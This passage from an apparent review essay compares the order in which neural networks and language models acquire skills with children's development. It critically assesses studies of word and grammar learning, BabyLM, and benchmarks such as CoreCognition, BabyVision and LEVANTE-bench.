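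Even if all networks shared a bias toward simplicity, they might not acquire capabilities in the same order, because what is simple depends on the form of the input. Telling which of two objects is in front is simple for a system with a depth camera, because the distance measurements show it almost directly. The same task can be more complex for a system that reads a description of the scene, because it may have to combine several sentences to work out the answer.

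### Skills that need other skills

A prerequisite could fix the order more firmly. If a learner has to carry digits to add large numbers, changing its training data should not make it good at large sums before it can carry.

*Skill-it! A Data-Driven Skills Framework for Understanding and Training Language Models* (Chen, Roberts and colleagues, 2023) represents relations between skills as a graph. An arrow runs from skill A to skill B if a model trained on an equal mixture of A and B needs no more data to learn B than a model trained on B alone. Researchers can test for an arrow by training models, but it means only that A helps a model learn B, and A may not be strictly necessary.

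One of their tests used chains of simple statements, such as "r is 1, y is the opposite of r, b is the opposite of y". To find the third value, the model has to work through the first two. A small language model trained on questions about all three positions needed 35.9 per cent fewer training steps to master the third than one trained only on the third. But the model trained only on the third also mastered it, so it must have acquired whatever earlier skills it needed without separate practice on them. A test for those skills might not have detected them before the model mastered the third position.

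In an experiment with three-digit sums, practice on the tens digit reduced the training needed for the ones digit by 32 per cent, although the ones digit can be worked out without the tens. Chen and colleagues note that models don't always learn the ones digit first. The order that helps a network learn can therefore differ from the order a schoolteacher would use.

Whether an order appears at all also depends on how researchers divide the data into skills. Chen and colleagues estimated graphs for three collections of text:

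| Collection | How they defined a skill | Share of possible arrows present |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca, a set of instructions for language models | Type of instruction | 97.4% |
| Pile of Law, a set of legal texts | Source of the text | 3.9% |
| Natural Instructions, a set of varied language tasks | Category of task | 42.7% |

In the first collection, nearly every skill helped nearly every other one, so the arrows imply almost no order. In the legal texts, hardly any skill helped another. Only the third collection had a structure that could favour some sequences over others, and even there an arrow might mean only that two tasks shared vocabulary.

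There is also a theoretical reason why intermediate steps help. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) defines a quantity called the leap, which is roughly the largest number of new inputs a network has to find at once. Suppose each input is 1 or −1 and the answer is the product x₁x₂x₃. Knowing only one or two of the inputs doesn't help predict the answer, so the network must find all three at once, and the leap is 3. If the answer is x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃, the network can find x₁ first, then x₂, then x₃, so the leap is only 1.

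The conjecture is that training time for d inputs grows roughly as d³ in the first case and d² in the second. With 100 inputs, the first would take about 100 times as long, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors. The paper proves a version of the conjecture only for certain functions and two-layer networks. It also illustrates how prerequisites depend on data, since both answers involve x₁x₂x₃ but only the second rewards the network for learning the earlier parts.

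### What should happen when the learner changes

The four explanations make different predictions about how an order would change:

| What comes first | With different data | At a larger scale | With a different architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong patterns | The order follows the new strengths | The network can learn more of the weak patterns | The order may disappear, as it does without a hidden layer |
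| Frequent skills | The order follows the new frequencies | The model gets further down the same list | Little change |
| Simple solutions | Different solutions may come first | Stages may be shorter, and more complex solutions become possible | The meaning of "simple" may change |
| Prerequisites | Strictly necessary steps stay in order, but merely helpful ones can move | The same steps remain necessary | The same, unless the new design solves the task another way |

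The theories' predictions about scale fit the agreement between models of different sizes. In the linear network, a small hidden layer can represent only the strongest patterns, which a larger network learns first. *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data* (2024) likewise approximates early learning by a function that depends on the data but not on the number of neurons. In these theories, the order in which patterns appear as networks get larger is nearly the same as the order in which they appear during training. In practice the two orders can differ because, as Michaud and colleagues acknowledge, larger networks also learn more from each example.

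Liu and colleagues' code-rich model agreed closely with one trained mostly on ordinary language. This is weak evidence for a universal order, because an order based on frequency could easily survive that change in data. If 91 skills had frequencies spread evenly, in ratio terms, over a thousandfold range, doubling one skill's frequency would move it up only about nine places. Most collections of text contain a lot of ordinary grammar and relatively little multistep arithmetic, so models that learn from them should agree whether or not there is a universal order.

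Rearranging the same texts is an even weaker test, because it changes when a model is trained on each example but not how many examples it is trained on in total. So it is unsurprising that the broad phases of learning stayed in the same order in *Curriculum Learning for LLM Pretraining*.

Larger changes in the data have larger effects. In the experiment with 500 artificial tasks, the researchers could have put any task first by making it the most common. Mixing in related skills can also make a model learn a skill earlier. When Chen and colleagues replaced three-quarters of a model's Spanish question-writing examples with English questions and with answers in both languages, its prediction error on Spanish questions was 4.1 per cent lower after the same amount of training. They measured the speed of learning rather than the full order in which skills emerged, but a model that learns one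 skill faster can acquire it before another that used to come first.

An animal experiment suggests that the form of the input also matters. In *Stage-like Emergence of Task Strategies in Animals and in Neural Networks*, Boyd-Meredith, Holobetz and Saxe (2025) trained mice to run along a virtual corridor and lick a spout in one of two zones. A pattern on the wall indicated which zone would give a reward. The mice first licked everywhere, then only in the two zones, then in the near zone and, if it gave nothing, the far one. Finally, they used the pattern to choose a zone. A small neural network went through the same four strategies in the same order.

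However, the researchers had chosen the network's inputs to make these stages possible. The network licked everywhere only because one input was always on, and it stopped licking after a reward only because another input recorded whether one had arrived. The experiment is good evidence that simple learning rules can produce animal-like stages, but weak evidence that a network with other inputs would go through the same ones.

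Text and infant experience differ far more than two collections of text do. A baby constantly sees objects go behind other objects and come out again. Writers rarely mention that a cup still exists after someone has shut the cupboard, because their readers already know. A language model reads an enormous number of capital letters, which mean nothing to a baby. Examples of many skills could be thousands of times more frequent in one kind of experience than in the other, and some skills would have no examples in one of them. If strength and frequency mostly determine the order of learning, language models and babies should acquire skills in quite different orders. The orders for crows and babies should be more similar, at least for skills involving hidden objects, because their surroundings are more alike.

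That leaves prerequisites as the most plausible source of an order for all learners. An environment can add prerequisites of its own, as when a player in a game must make a tool before practising with it. But prerequisites only constrain the order of two skills when one depends on the other. Suppose five skills with objects must come in a fixed sequence, and so must five skills with language, but neither group depends on the other. The ten skills can then emerge in 252 orders. A learner that acquires all the object skills first and one that acquires all the language skills first would both obey every prerequisite, yet the rank correlation between their orders would be −0.52.

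## Do language models learn language in the order children do?

Language is probably the best place to look for an order that AI systems share with children, because children and language models both learn it from examples. But a child hears at most about 30 to 40 million words by the age of three, while even openly released models routinely train on trillions, as Frank notes in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (2026). Children also see and handle much of what people are talking about.

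### The order in children

In *A First Language* (1973), Roger Brown tracked how three American children, whom he called Adam, Eve and Sarah, mastered fourteen small pieces of English grammar, mostly endings and short words. He counted an item as mastered once the child used it in at least 90 per cent of the places where adult English requires it. On average the -ing of "walking" came first, then the plural -s, the possessive 's, the -ed of "walked" and the -s of "she walks", with other items in between. Eve mastered them at a much younger age than the other two, but the rank correlation between any two children's orders was about 0.87. Jill and Peter de Villiers (1973) found a similar order in 21 other children.

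The plural, possessive and "she walks" endings sound the same, so pronunciation can hardly explain why children master them at different times. Brown also found that the order did not match how often the parents used each item. "A" and "the" are among the most common words in English, yet the children mastered them after the possessive. He thought complexity of meaning and grammar mattered more.

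To study children's vocabulary, researchers rely on parents to fill in the MacArthur-Bates Communicative Development Inventory (CDI), a checklist of several hundred words, by ticking the ones their child says. An open database called Wordbank collects the results. A word's age of acquisition is the age at which half of the children say it. These ages rank words for a population, so an individual child may learn many of them in a different order.

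### Three grammatical skills

In *Language acquisition* (2023), Evanson, Lakretz and King trained 48 copies of a small GPT-2 model on Wikipedia articles, each from a different random start. Every 100 training steps, they gave the models 96 language tests, which compared grammatical sentences with ungrammatical ones. All the models scored above chance on 64 of the tests by the end of training, and the order in which they learned those 64 had an average correlation of 0.74 between models.

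The children's data came from an earlier study of 54 Hebrew speakers aged 18 months to 6 years, which divided eleven grammatical structures into three stages. Evanson and colleagues found a good match among their tests for only one structure per stage: simple sentences ("The boy sang"), questions with words such as "what", and relative clauses ("The boy that I saw sang"). The models were tested on making the verb agree with its subject in each kind of sentence. In 46 of the 48 models, the three skills emerged in the same order as in the children.

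Three skills can be learned in six orders, so if each of the 48 models had learned them in a random order, about eight would have matched the children's order. Evanson and colleagues therefore calculate that chance could almost never produce 46 matches. But the models had the same design and training text, and such models tend to learn skills in the same order as each other, so the 48 models are closer to one observation repeated many times. A single random order of three skills would match the children's one time in six.

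The result also depends on the pass mark. The models matched the children's order when a pass meant 55 per cent accuracy, slightly above the 50 per cent expected from guessing. When Evanson and colleagues ranked the tests by when a model reached 90 per cent of its own final accuracy, agreement in simple sentences was among the last skills to emerge, and one type of long-distance question was among the first. They suspect that this second ranking is unreliable, because a model that never does well on a test can reach 90 per cent of its final accuracy early through noise.

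The models probably did not learn the third skill. In "The cat of the lady is hungry", a model can choose "is" by matching the verb to the nearest noun. In "The cat of the ladies is hungry", that method wrongly gives "are". On relative clauses where the two nouns differed in number, the models never scored above chance, and on questions they barely reached it. A GPT-2 model trained on far more text scored above 75 per cent on these harder sentences, so the smaller models probably needed more text.

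The children's scores have a different problem, which is that rare structures will seem to emerge late. A child counted as having a structure only if they used it in a recording of about 150 utterances. If one in 200 of a child's utterances contains a relative clause, a recording of that length will contain none nearly half the time, even if the child has mastered them.

Evanson and colleagues also found that the models' scores on 95 per cent of the tests began to improve within the first 300 training steps, including on those the models learned last. The models therefore started learning harder sentences before they had mastered simple ones, and a shared order does not show that one skill is a prerequisite for the next.

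### When each word is learned

Vocabulary allows a much larger comparison. For *Word Acquisition in Neural Language Models*, Chang and Bergen (2021) trained four models on novels and Wikipedia articles and tracked when they learned 611 words from the CDI. Two were transformers (GPT-2 and BERT), and two were LSTMs, an older design that reads a sentence one word at a time. At about 200 points in training, the researchers measured how well each model predicted each word in new sentences. They counted a word as learned once a model's predictions reached the halfway point between random guessing and its best for that word.

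They then looked for properties of words that predicted when children and models learned them:

| Property of the word | Children learn it | Models learn it |
|---|---|---|
| More frequent | Earlier | Earlier |
| More concrete | Earlier | At about the same time |
| More letters | Later | Earlier |
| Found in longer sentences | Later | Later, in three of the four models |
| Noun rather than verb | Earlier | Later in two models, with no clear difference in the others |

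Frequency alone explained 91 to 94 per cent of the variation in the models, but only 1 per cent in children. All five properties together explained 92 to 95 per cent in the models and 43 per cent in children.

The 1 per cent figure makes frequency look less important to children than it is. Children learn some common words, such as "if" and "which", late, and this hides their tendency to learn frequent words earlier than rare ones of the same kind. Once Chang and Bergen accounted for the other properties, frequency did help to predict the children's order, though it was still far less dominant than in the models.

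Children start with words such as "mommy", "ball", "dog" and "woof", while the models started with "the", "of", "and" and "was". "Yum" was among the first words for children and among the last for all four models.

Part of this difference comes from the training text, since words like "yum" are rare in encyclopedias. The frequencies of the CDI words in the models' text correlated at only 0.78 with their frequencies in speech to children. The two measures of learning also differ. A model has to predict "of" from the words around it, which is easy because "of" is so common, whereas a child has to want to say it. But neither difference obviously explains why concreteness matters for children and not for models. Chang and Bergen attribute this to children connecting words to things they can see and touch.

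### Four abilities over one training run

Shah, Bhardwaj and Varma (2024), in *Development of Cognitive Intelligence in Pre-trained Language Models*, looked beyond language. They tested 1,232 checkpoints from eight sizes of Pythia model on four abilities:

- Number: does the model represent 8 and 9 as more alike than 2 and 9? People take longer to compare numbers that are close together.
- Grammar: does it prefer acceptable sentences, on a collection of 67 tests called BLiMP that Evanson and colleagues also drew on?
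- Concepts: does it treat a pigeon as a more typical bird than an ostrich, as people do?
- Reasoning: can it complete Raven's matrices, puzzles with a missing piece in a pattern, when someone turns the shapes into numbers?

Models of all sizes made most of their progress between about 100 million and 20 billion tokens of training. Shah and colleagues call this a window of maximal alignment with human development, and suggest that later training makes models better at predicting text without making them more like people. That fits the scores for number and concepts, which became unstable after the window, but not the scores for grammar and reasoning, which kept rising.

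The models' grammar improved most between 250 million and 7 billion training tokens, and their reasoning between 1 and 20 billion. Children also learn most of their grammar before school, while their reasoning improves through adolescence. Shah and colleagues describe the match in order as weak. That seems right, because the two ranges mostly overlap and two abilities would appear in the expected order half the time by chance.

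The tests also don't measure how much a model resembles a child. The number and concept tests look for patterns found in adults, and the other two count correct answers. A model that improves on all four is becoming more like an adult, but it may not be passing through the same stages as children. To find out, researchers would need to compare its mistakes at each checkpoint with those of children at different ages.

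### Does more childlike text help?

These models all learned mainly from text that no child hears. A next step is to train models on language closer in amount and kind to what a child hears and see whether the order changes.

Most of this work comes from the BabyLM Challenge, a yearly competition that began in 2023. In its main tracks, teams train a model on at most 10 million or 100 million words. Speech to children makes up about 28 per cent of the 100-million-word collection that Gul, Cotterell and colleagues describe in *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (2026). Most of the rest is children's stories, film subtitles and Wikipedia in simple English. Researchers don't agree on what a realistic collection would contain, according to *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (2026).

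In the first BabyLM Challenge, some teams used their models to predict the ages at which children learn words. *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* (2025) lists average errors of 2.05 to 2.07 months for these entries. None beat the organisers' baseline, a small standard model with an error of 2.04 months. All these scores fall within about one day of each other, which is too small a difference to show that any training method made a model more childlike.

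Most entries were also judged only after training. *The potential -- and the pitfalls -- of using pre-trained language models* (2025) describes regular testing during pretraining as a step researchers often overlook. Since 2025, BabyLM has required teams to submit checkpoints, partly to allow comparisons between the models' progress and children's. Teams save a checkpoint after every million words of training up to 10 million, and then at wider intervals.

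*Specialization, Diversity, and Scaling in Child-Scale Language Models* (Feng and Frank, 2026) makes the most direct comparison. Feng and Frank trained small GPT-2 models on transcripts from BabyView, a set of home recordings made from young children's point of view, and on artificial conversations with a two-year-old. They predicted the age at which children learn each word from its frequency, concreteness and word class, then tested whether adding the order in which the models learned the words improved the prediction.

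Knowing the models' order did not help predict the children's ages once the three simple properties were taken into account. The test used a score called AIC, which falls when a new predictor improves the fit enough to justify the added complexity. The threshold, set in advance, was a fall of more than 2, but AIC rose by 0.66. After accounting for the three properties, the remaining correlation between the models' order and the children's ages was only −0.085.

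Feng and Frank also tried to predict which words a particular child could say, using 65 parent reports on 20 children. A model trained on speech from that child's own home did slightly better than models trained on speech from other homes. But word frequency alone was a better predictor, and once they accounted for frequency, the model's advantage over those from other homes reversed. The models may have had too little to learn from, since all the usable BabyView transcripts together came to 4.67 million words, far fewer than a three-year-old has heard.

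Grammar is harder to judge, because models trained on two kinds of childlike text had different strengths. Those trained on the real recordings did much better on words such as "any" and "ever", which normally appear in negatives or questions, while those trained on the artificial conversations did better on quantifiers, such as "more than". So there may be no single order for models trained on child-directed speech. After only 25,000 words of the real recordings, a model had gained 33.5 percentage points on choosing between forms such as "he" and "him", but almost nothing on making verbs agree with their subjects. Brown's children were also late to master the -s of "she walks". The parallel is loose, because the model's early gains were mostly in things it can learn from a few neighbouring words.

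Training on speech to children may have a clearer effect on the broad order in which models learn meaning and grammar. In *Is Child-Directed Language Optimized for Word Learning?*, Padovani, Jumelet and colleagues (2026) trained models on speech to children, speech between adults and written text. The models learned the meanings of verbs before they became reliable at syntax. The gap was larger for speech than for writing, and largest for speech to children. Children likewise say single words for months before combining them.

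This is the opposite of Turner's guess that language models master syntax before semantics. Shah and colleagues found an order closer to his, with word forms first, then syntax, then semantics. But the semantic tests in their grammar suite cover uses of words such as "any" and "at least", which are harder than knowing roughly what "eat" means. So both studies may be right, and Turner's guess is too vague to test until someone specifies which parts of meaning it covers.

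The evidence that childlike text changes the order is therefore limited to this broad pattern. Such text also does not reliably make models better at grammar. *BabyBabelLM* (2025) describes a study in which training on speech to children gave no consistent benefit in English, French or German. It also describes a German experiment in which complex sentences helped models learn syntax, while fragments helped them learn words. Changing the mixture of sentences could therefore lead models to learn one skill earlier relative to the other.

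In *Acquiring Linguistic Knowledge from Multimodal Input*, Amariucai and Warstadt (2024) found that adding images to training made no consistent difference to language models' grammar, although concreteness matters a lot to children. They trained models on 10 or 100 million words, with between zero and 4 million images. With 10 million words, grammar accuracy was 64.0 per cent without images and 64.5 per cent with the most images. They trained only one model for each combination and did not measure the order in which skills emerged. The images came from Wikipedia, so they were a poor substitute for watching someone hold up a ball and say "ball".

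### Children speed up

A model and a child could learn words in the same order but on very different timetables. Frank analysed repeated parent reports on 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months who were learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child says a given word grow in proportion to t^κ, where t is the child's age and κ measures how much learning accelerates. If κ is 1, every hour of listening counts equally, and doubling a child's age doubles the odds. If κ is 10, doubling the age multiplies the odds by 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

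The estimates for children ranged from 10.6 to 13.3 across five datasets. The estimates for GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children clustered around 1. Frank suggests that children's memory and processing improve with age, and that children use the words they know to work out new ones. He points out that his evidence is a statistical fit, not an experiment, and that parent reports also reflect how readily a child speaks.

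Children can learn words faster as they get older without learning them in a different order. Frank's main model gives each word a fixed difficulty, so fast and slow learners are expected to learn words in the same order. But this acceleration does weaken the link between how often children hear a word and how early they learn it. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler may hear "ibex" a few times at the zoo and repeat it the next day. A language model that learns words in order of frequency will have trouble reproducing this pattern.

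### What a match would mean

A correlation between the orders in which children and models learn words may not be evidence that they develop in the same way, because both orders could depend on word frequency. If the models' order correlated with frequency at 0.9 and the children's at 0.5, frequency alone would produce a correlation of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45 between the two orders, even if the two kinds of learner had nothing else in common. Simplicity could have the same effect. Relative clauses are both rarer and more complex than simple sentences, so almost any learner would probably find them harder.

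One could reasonably object that frequency is a real common cause, so removing its effect discards part of what children and models share. That matters if the question is whether both learn from repeated exposure. But if the order depends on frequency, we could infer little from it about a system trained on other data, such as video, or about which of two equally common skills comes next.

The most informative items are those for which frequency and ease predict different orders of learning. For example, children learn "if" late even though it is common in speech to them. "Yum" is a weaker example because it is common around babies but rare in books. Researchers could also change how often a structure appears in a model's training text and see whether the model learns it earlier or later. They can't control everything a child hears, but they can compare children who hear the structure more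 or less often at home. If extra exposure moved a structure much further forward in models than in children, models and children would be following different rules, even where their usual orders agree.

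## Do AI systems master what infants master first?

In their first year, babies learn mostly nonverbal things, such as that solid objects block each other and that people reach for things they want. If AI systems learned in the same order, they would also master these things early.

Many AI researchers expect AI systems to master infants' earliest skills last. Hans Moravec, a robotics researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the classic statement of this view in *Mind Children* (1988). He observed that computers could match adults on intelligence tests and at draughts, while nobody could give them the perception and mobility of a one-year-old. Researchers now call this contrast Moravec's paradox.

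Moravec used evolution to explain why infant skills are hard to reproduce in machines. Animals' ability to see and move has evolved over hundreds of millions of years, so it depends on a great deal of machinery that people never notice. Abstract reasoning evolved recently and depends on much less. If he was right, engineers should find infant skills hard to reproduce in any kind of system. A simpler explanation is that developers have mostly trained their models on text, which rarely describes what babies see every day. In that case, a system trained on video should learn some infant skills fairly easily.

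Selective attention may also partly explain the paradox. People notice when a computer beats them at something hard or fails at something easy, but they rarely remark on tasks that are easy for both or hard for both. A fair test needs a list of abilities chosen in advance, with the age at which children acquire each one.

### Twelve abilities in three stages

In *Core Knowledge Deficits in Multi-Modal Language Models*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2025) drew up such a list for multimodal models, which take images or video as well as text. Their benchmark, CoreCognition, has 1,503 questions on twelve abilities. They assigned the abilities to three of Piaget's stages, leaving out the preoperational stage because they regard it as a transition.

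Each question comes with pictures or a video and a few possible answers. For object permanence, a video might show someone hiding a ball under one of several cups and shuffling the cups, and the model has to say where the ball is. Li and colleagues tested 230 models with eleven prompts. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for people and two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, the second of which works through a problem in steps before answering.

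| Stage | Ability | People | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensorimotor | Boundary (where one object ends and another begins) | 86 | 87 | 79 |
| Sensorimotor | Continuity (a partly hidden object is still one object) | 79 | 63 | 64 |
| Sensorimotor | Permanence | 88 | 53 | 57 |
| Sensorimotor | Spatiality (where things are) | 76 | 68 | 61 |
| Sensorimotor | Perceptual constancy (a distant object has not shrunk) | 91 | 81 | 88 |
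| Concrete operational | Intuitive physics | 92 | 59 | 75 |
| Concrete operational | Perspective-taking (what someone else sees) | 92 | 43 | 55 |
| Concrete operational | Conservation (pouring water does not change its amount) | 89 | 70 | 78 |
| Concrete operational | Hierarchy (all roses are flowers) | 72 | 58 | 75 |
| Formal operational | Understanding intentions | 82 | 85 | 88 |
| Formal operational | Mechanical reasoning | 88 | 78 | 85 |
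| Formal operational | Tool use | 92 | 97 | 98 |

Across the models, scores were significantly higher for the formal operational abilities than for either of the other groups. Li and colleagues conclude that models do well on abilities that children acquire late and poorly on those that children acquire early.

The individual scores look less like a reversal. GPT-4o does worst on the middle group, averaging 71 per cent on the sensorimotor abilities, 57 on the concrete operational ones and 87 on the formal operational ones. Its second-best ability is telling where one object ends and another begins, which is among the first things babies can do. Ranking each model's twelve scores from highest to lowest and comparing them with the order of the stages gives a rank correlation (ρ) of about −0.26 for GPT-4o and −0.45 for o1. A complete reversal would give −0.94 rather than −1, because abilities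 in the same stage share a rank.

These scores come from fully trained models, so they are only a proxy for the order in which abilities emerged during training. A model might have learned object permanence early and then levelled off at 53 per cent.

### Are the stages right?

The result also depends on when children acquire each ability, and Li and colleagues place some abilities oddly. They put understanding intentions in the formal operational stage, which starts at about eleven, yet their own example is seeing someone reach for a cup and realising that they want to drink. Amanda Woodward (1998) found that six-month-olds who had watched a hand reach repeatedly for one of two toys expected it to reach for the same toy after the toys swapped places. Shari Liu and colleagues (2017), whom Li and colleagues cite, found that ten-month-olds judge how much someone wants a goal by how hard that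 person works for it.

Tool use has a similar problem, because babies pull a cloth or a string to get a toy before their first birthday. Intuitive physics is in the middle group, although by two and a half months babies seem to expect barriers to be solid.

Moving these three abilities to infancy changes ρ from −0.26 to 0.30 for GPT-4o, and from −0.45 to 0.10 for o1. With only twelve abilities, none of the four values is clearly different from zero. So both models' scores fit an order unrelated to the human one at least as well as they fit a reversed one.

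Li and colleagues' questions about intentions are probably harder than anything a six-month-old faces, but so are their questions about the early abilities. They deliberately made the questions harder than the tasks psychologists give to children, because the models have the knowledge of educated adults. A baby who can find a toy under a cloth could not follow a ball through a few shuffles of the cups. A model that picks the wrong cup may have object permanence but have lost track of the ball, much as the young crows seemed to lose track of a worm that passed under several covers.

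The format of the questions matters too. Tool-use questions need only a still picture, while permanence questions normally need a video or a series of frames, and fewer than ten work with a single image. A model that receives only a few frames may miss the moment when the ball moved, but it might work out which tool opens a bottle from the question and answer options alone. Li and colleagues tried to exclude questions with such shortcuts. Giving the models the questions without the pictures would show how well this worked.

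### Problems with the numbers

Li and colleagues correct for guessing by dividing each score by the score expected from chance. This favours abilities tested with more options, because 60 per cent on four-option questions becomes 2.4, while a perfect score on true-or-false questions becomes only 2. The uncorrected scores show a similar upward trend, however, so the main finding does not depend on the correction.

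The paper's main table gives the human average as 86.98 per cent, which puts o1, at 74.91 per cent, about 12 points behind. But the text gives the gap as 15.91 points, which implies a human average of 90.82 per cent. The gaps it gives for two other models imply the same average.

Seven of the 30 models in the table score 55 to 83 per cent on perspective-taking and only 24 to 35 on intentions, whereas the others score 25 to 55 on perspective-taking and 52 to 88 on intentions. Swapping the seven models' two scores would bring them roughly into line with the rest, so the scores may have been entered the wrong way round. If so, correcting this would make the late abilities look even better.

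### Does size help?

Li and colleagues also compared how much each ability improved with size, across models from 1 billion to 110 billion parameters. Seven of the nine abilities in the first two stages improved significantly less than the formal operational ones. Perceptual constancy and hierarchy were the exceptions. If early abilities improve less with size, a model has to be larger to reach a given score on them, which would partly reverse the order in which abilities appear as models grow. However, a line fitted through more than 200 models cannot separate the effect of size from that of training data or design.

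Perspective-taking even got worse as models grew. Psychologists test it in children with Piaget's three-mountain task, in which a child looks at a miniature landscape and must work out what a doll sitting elsewhere can see. Young children tend to choose their own view rather than the doll's. Li and colleagues suspect that larger models have a stronger bias of the same kind, but perspective-taking is among the suspicious columns, so the finding needs checking.

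Li and colleagues tested whether correct answers reflected understanding by altering 45 of the questions so that the right answer became wrong. One original picture shows a bridge of constant width that looks narrower as it stretches out to sea. In the altered picture, the bridge actually tapers. GPT-4o explained the tapering as an illusion of perspective, as if it were answering the original question. Many models passed one version of a question but failed the other, and the largest models were not reliably better. Some of the high scores on early abilities are therefore doubtful, as well as the low ones.

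Models may fail some of the tasks because they do not use knowledge they have. Li and colleagues found that describing the relevant concept in the prompt raised accuracy by more than 6 per cent, while most other prompts did not help. Infants can similarly fail to act on what they know, as when they expect a hidden toy to be there but do not reach for it.

The benchmark also provides evidence on whether early abilities are prerequisites for later ones. If a model needed permanence to understand tools, models with poor permanence scores should also do badly on tool use. But scores on permanence, spatiality and continuity correlated only weakly with scores on most later abilities. Noise in the early tests could also explain the weak correlations, especially since scores on the same early abilities did predict how well models performed on most of 26 other benchmarks. Still, GPT-4o got nearly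 all of the tool questions right and only about half of the permanence questions, so a model doesn't need to do well on the benchmark's permanence test to answer questions about tools.

### Vision without much language

*Baby Vision* (Chen, Xie and colleagues, January 2026) introduces a benchmark designed to reduce the role of language. The researchers were worried by an earlier finding that a model could answer 42.9 per cent of the college-level questions in the MMMU benchmark without seeing the pictures. Their benchmark has 388 questions about pictures with little text in them. The questions test spotting small differences, following lines, understanding three-dimensional shapes and recognising visual patterns.

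The best model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro Preview, answered 49.7 per cent of the questions correctly. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 got 34.4 per cent and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got 14.2 per cent. Sixteen adults with university degrees averaged 94.1 per cent. According to Chen and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro scores 92.8 per cent on MMMU, a test too hard for six-year-olds.

For comparison, 20 children at each of four ages (three, six, ten and twelve) answered 20 of the questions. Most of the models scored well below the average three-year-old. Gemini scored above the three-year-olds but about 20 points below the six-year-olds.

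This result is striking, but it comes from a small test. On 20 questions, a gap of 20 points is four questions, and all the children came from one school. "Baby" is also an exaggeration, since the questions include mazes, metro maps, folded paper and unfolded cubes, and Chen and colleagues chose the types of task from textbooks for children under twelve and from tests of visual development. The benchmark shows that models were far behind people at these tasks, but it does not rank the tasks by the age at which children master them, so it cannot show whether models learn them in reverse order.

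The models' mistakes suggest why they do badly on these tasks. When people follow a tangled line, they keep their eyes on it through each crossing. The models described the route in words, as in "follow the line to the left, then down", and often switched to a different line at a crossing. On one type of line-following question, Gemini scored 83 per cent and GPT-5.2 scored 56 per cent, while most other models scored zero or close to it. On a task that involved counting stacked blocks, some of them hidden, no proprietary model scored above 21 per cent, though the adults got every question right.

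Chen and colleagues also let image generators answer by drawing on the picture, since people often solve a maze by tracing a path. This did not help much. The best generator scored 18.3 per cent on a related set of questions, and none of the three they tested solved a maze.

### How quickly the scores rose

Qwen, Alibaba's AI team, reported much higher scores on the same benchmark in August 2026. These figures are from the model card for Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters. The third column is for models with access to "CI", apparently a code interpreter, which would let a model run programs to crop or measure an image.

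| Model | Without CI | With CI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 12.6% | not given |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28.9% | not given |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 64.7% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 65.7% | 85.6% |

In January, the best model was 44 points behind the adults. By August, a fairly small model that anyone could download was 28 points behind without the extra tool and less than 9 points behind with it. The two 27B models have the same number of parameters, so size cannot explain why one scored more than twice as high as the other. Chen and colleagues had found that size helped only modestly. Within one family of Qwen models, going from 8 billion to 235 billion parameters raised the score from 13.1 to 22.2 per cent.

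Alibaba's own figures give some reason to doubt that the newer model has much better vision in general. The newer 27B model scored 36.8 points higher than the older one on this benchmark, but only 3 points higher on ERQA (65.5, up from 62.5), which tests the kind of visual reasoning a robot needs, and less than 2 points higher on RealWorldQA, which asks about everyday photographs. Perhaps Alibaba trained it on similar puzzles. Chen and colleagues had collected 1,400 training questions of the same kinds to see how much practice would help. A gain from such training might not transfer to other visual tasks, though it would still have some value, since children also get better at mazes by doing mazes.

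In Alibaba's table, Claude Opus 4.6 beats Qwen3.8-27B on a broad test of expert knowledge, by 40.0 per cent to 30.8, but gets less than a fifth of Qwen's score on the visual puzzles. The two models therefore rank in opposite orders on an adult skill and a childhood one. Alibaba, which makes Qwen, ran the comparison, but Chen and colleagues had reported a similarly low score for the previous version of Claude.

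Other researchers can check the result for Qwen3.8-27B because its weights are public. They can't do this with the downloadable version of the largest Qwen3.8 model because only the hosted version has vision.

### Comparing models with children aged five to twelve

Comparing averages cannot show whether the same things are difficult for a model and a child. *LEVANTE-bench* (Tan, Cardinal and colleagues, 2026) used much better data for this purpose, from 1,547 children aged five to twelve in Colombia, Germany and Canada. The six tasks were vocabulary, sentence understanding, mathematics, theory of mind, matrix reasoning (completing a pattern of shapes) and mental rotation (deciding which of two shapes is a rotated copy of a third and which is its mirror image).

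Not every child saw every question, because the tests adapted to how well each child was doing. Tan and colleagues therefore estimated an ability θ for each child and a difficulty δ for each question. In the simplest version of their model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = e^(θ − δ) / (1 + e^(θ − δ))

A child whose ability equals the difficulty of a question has a 50 per cent chance of getting it right, and a child whose ability is one unit higher has a 73 per cent chance. The full versions also allow for guessing. From these estimates, the researchers could work out how the whole group would have done on every question.

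They compared the children with 19 open models and three commercial ones (GPT 5.3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash). Larger models were generally more accurate and agreed more closely with the children about which of the six tasks were hard. Even the commercial models agreed with the children less than two random halves of the children agreed with each other. The main reasons were that the models did very well on vocabulary and very badly on mental rotation, where they all scored close to chance.

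This is evidence against a simple reversal. If models found early skills hard and late ones easy, a better model would have matched the children's ranking of tasks less closely. But the result covers only six tasks, and none of them tests anything a baby can do.

Agreement on individual questions was much weaker, and some of the differences look like Moravec's paradox on a small scale. In mathematics, children had most trouble with multiplication and fractions, while the models had most trouble with counting objects in a picture, which children learn years earlier. But GPT 5.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro answered every mathematics question correctly, so the strongest models no longer showed this difference. The models also did better at rotating three-dimensional shapes than flat ones, while the children did better with flat shapes.

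Tan and colleagues then compared the models' mistakes with children's. In mathematics, sentence understanding and theory of mind, the smallest models' pattern of wrong answers was closest to that of the less able children, who were often younger. Larger models' patterns were closer to those of more able children. On vocabulary and matrix reasoning, the match depended more on the particular model than on its size.

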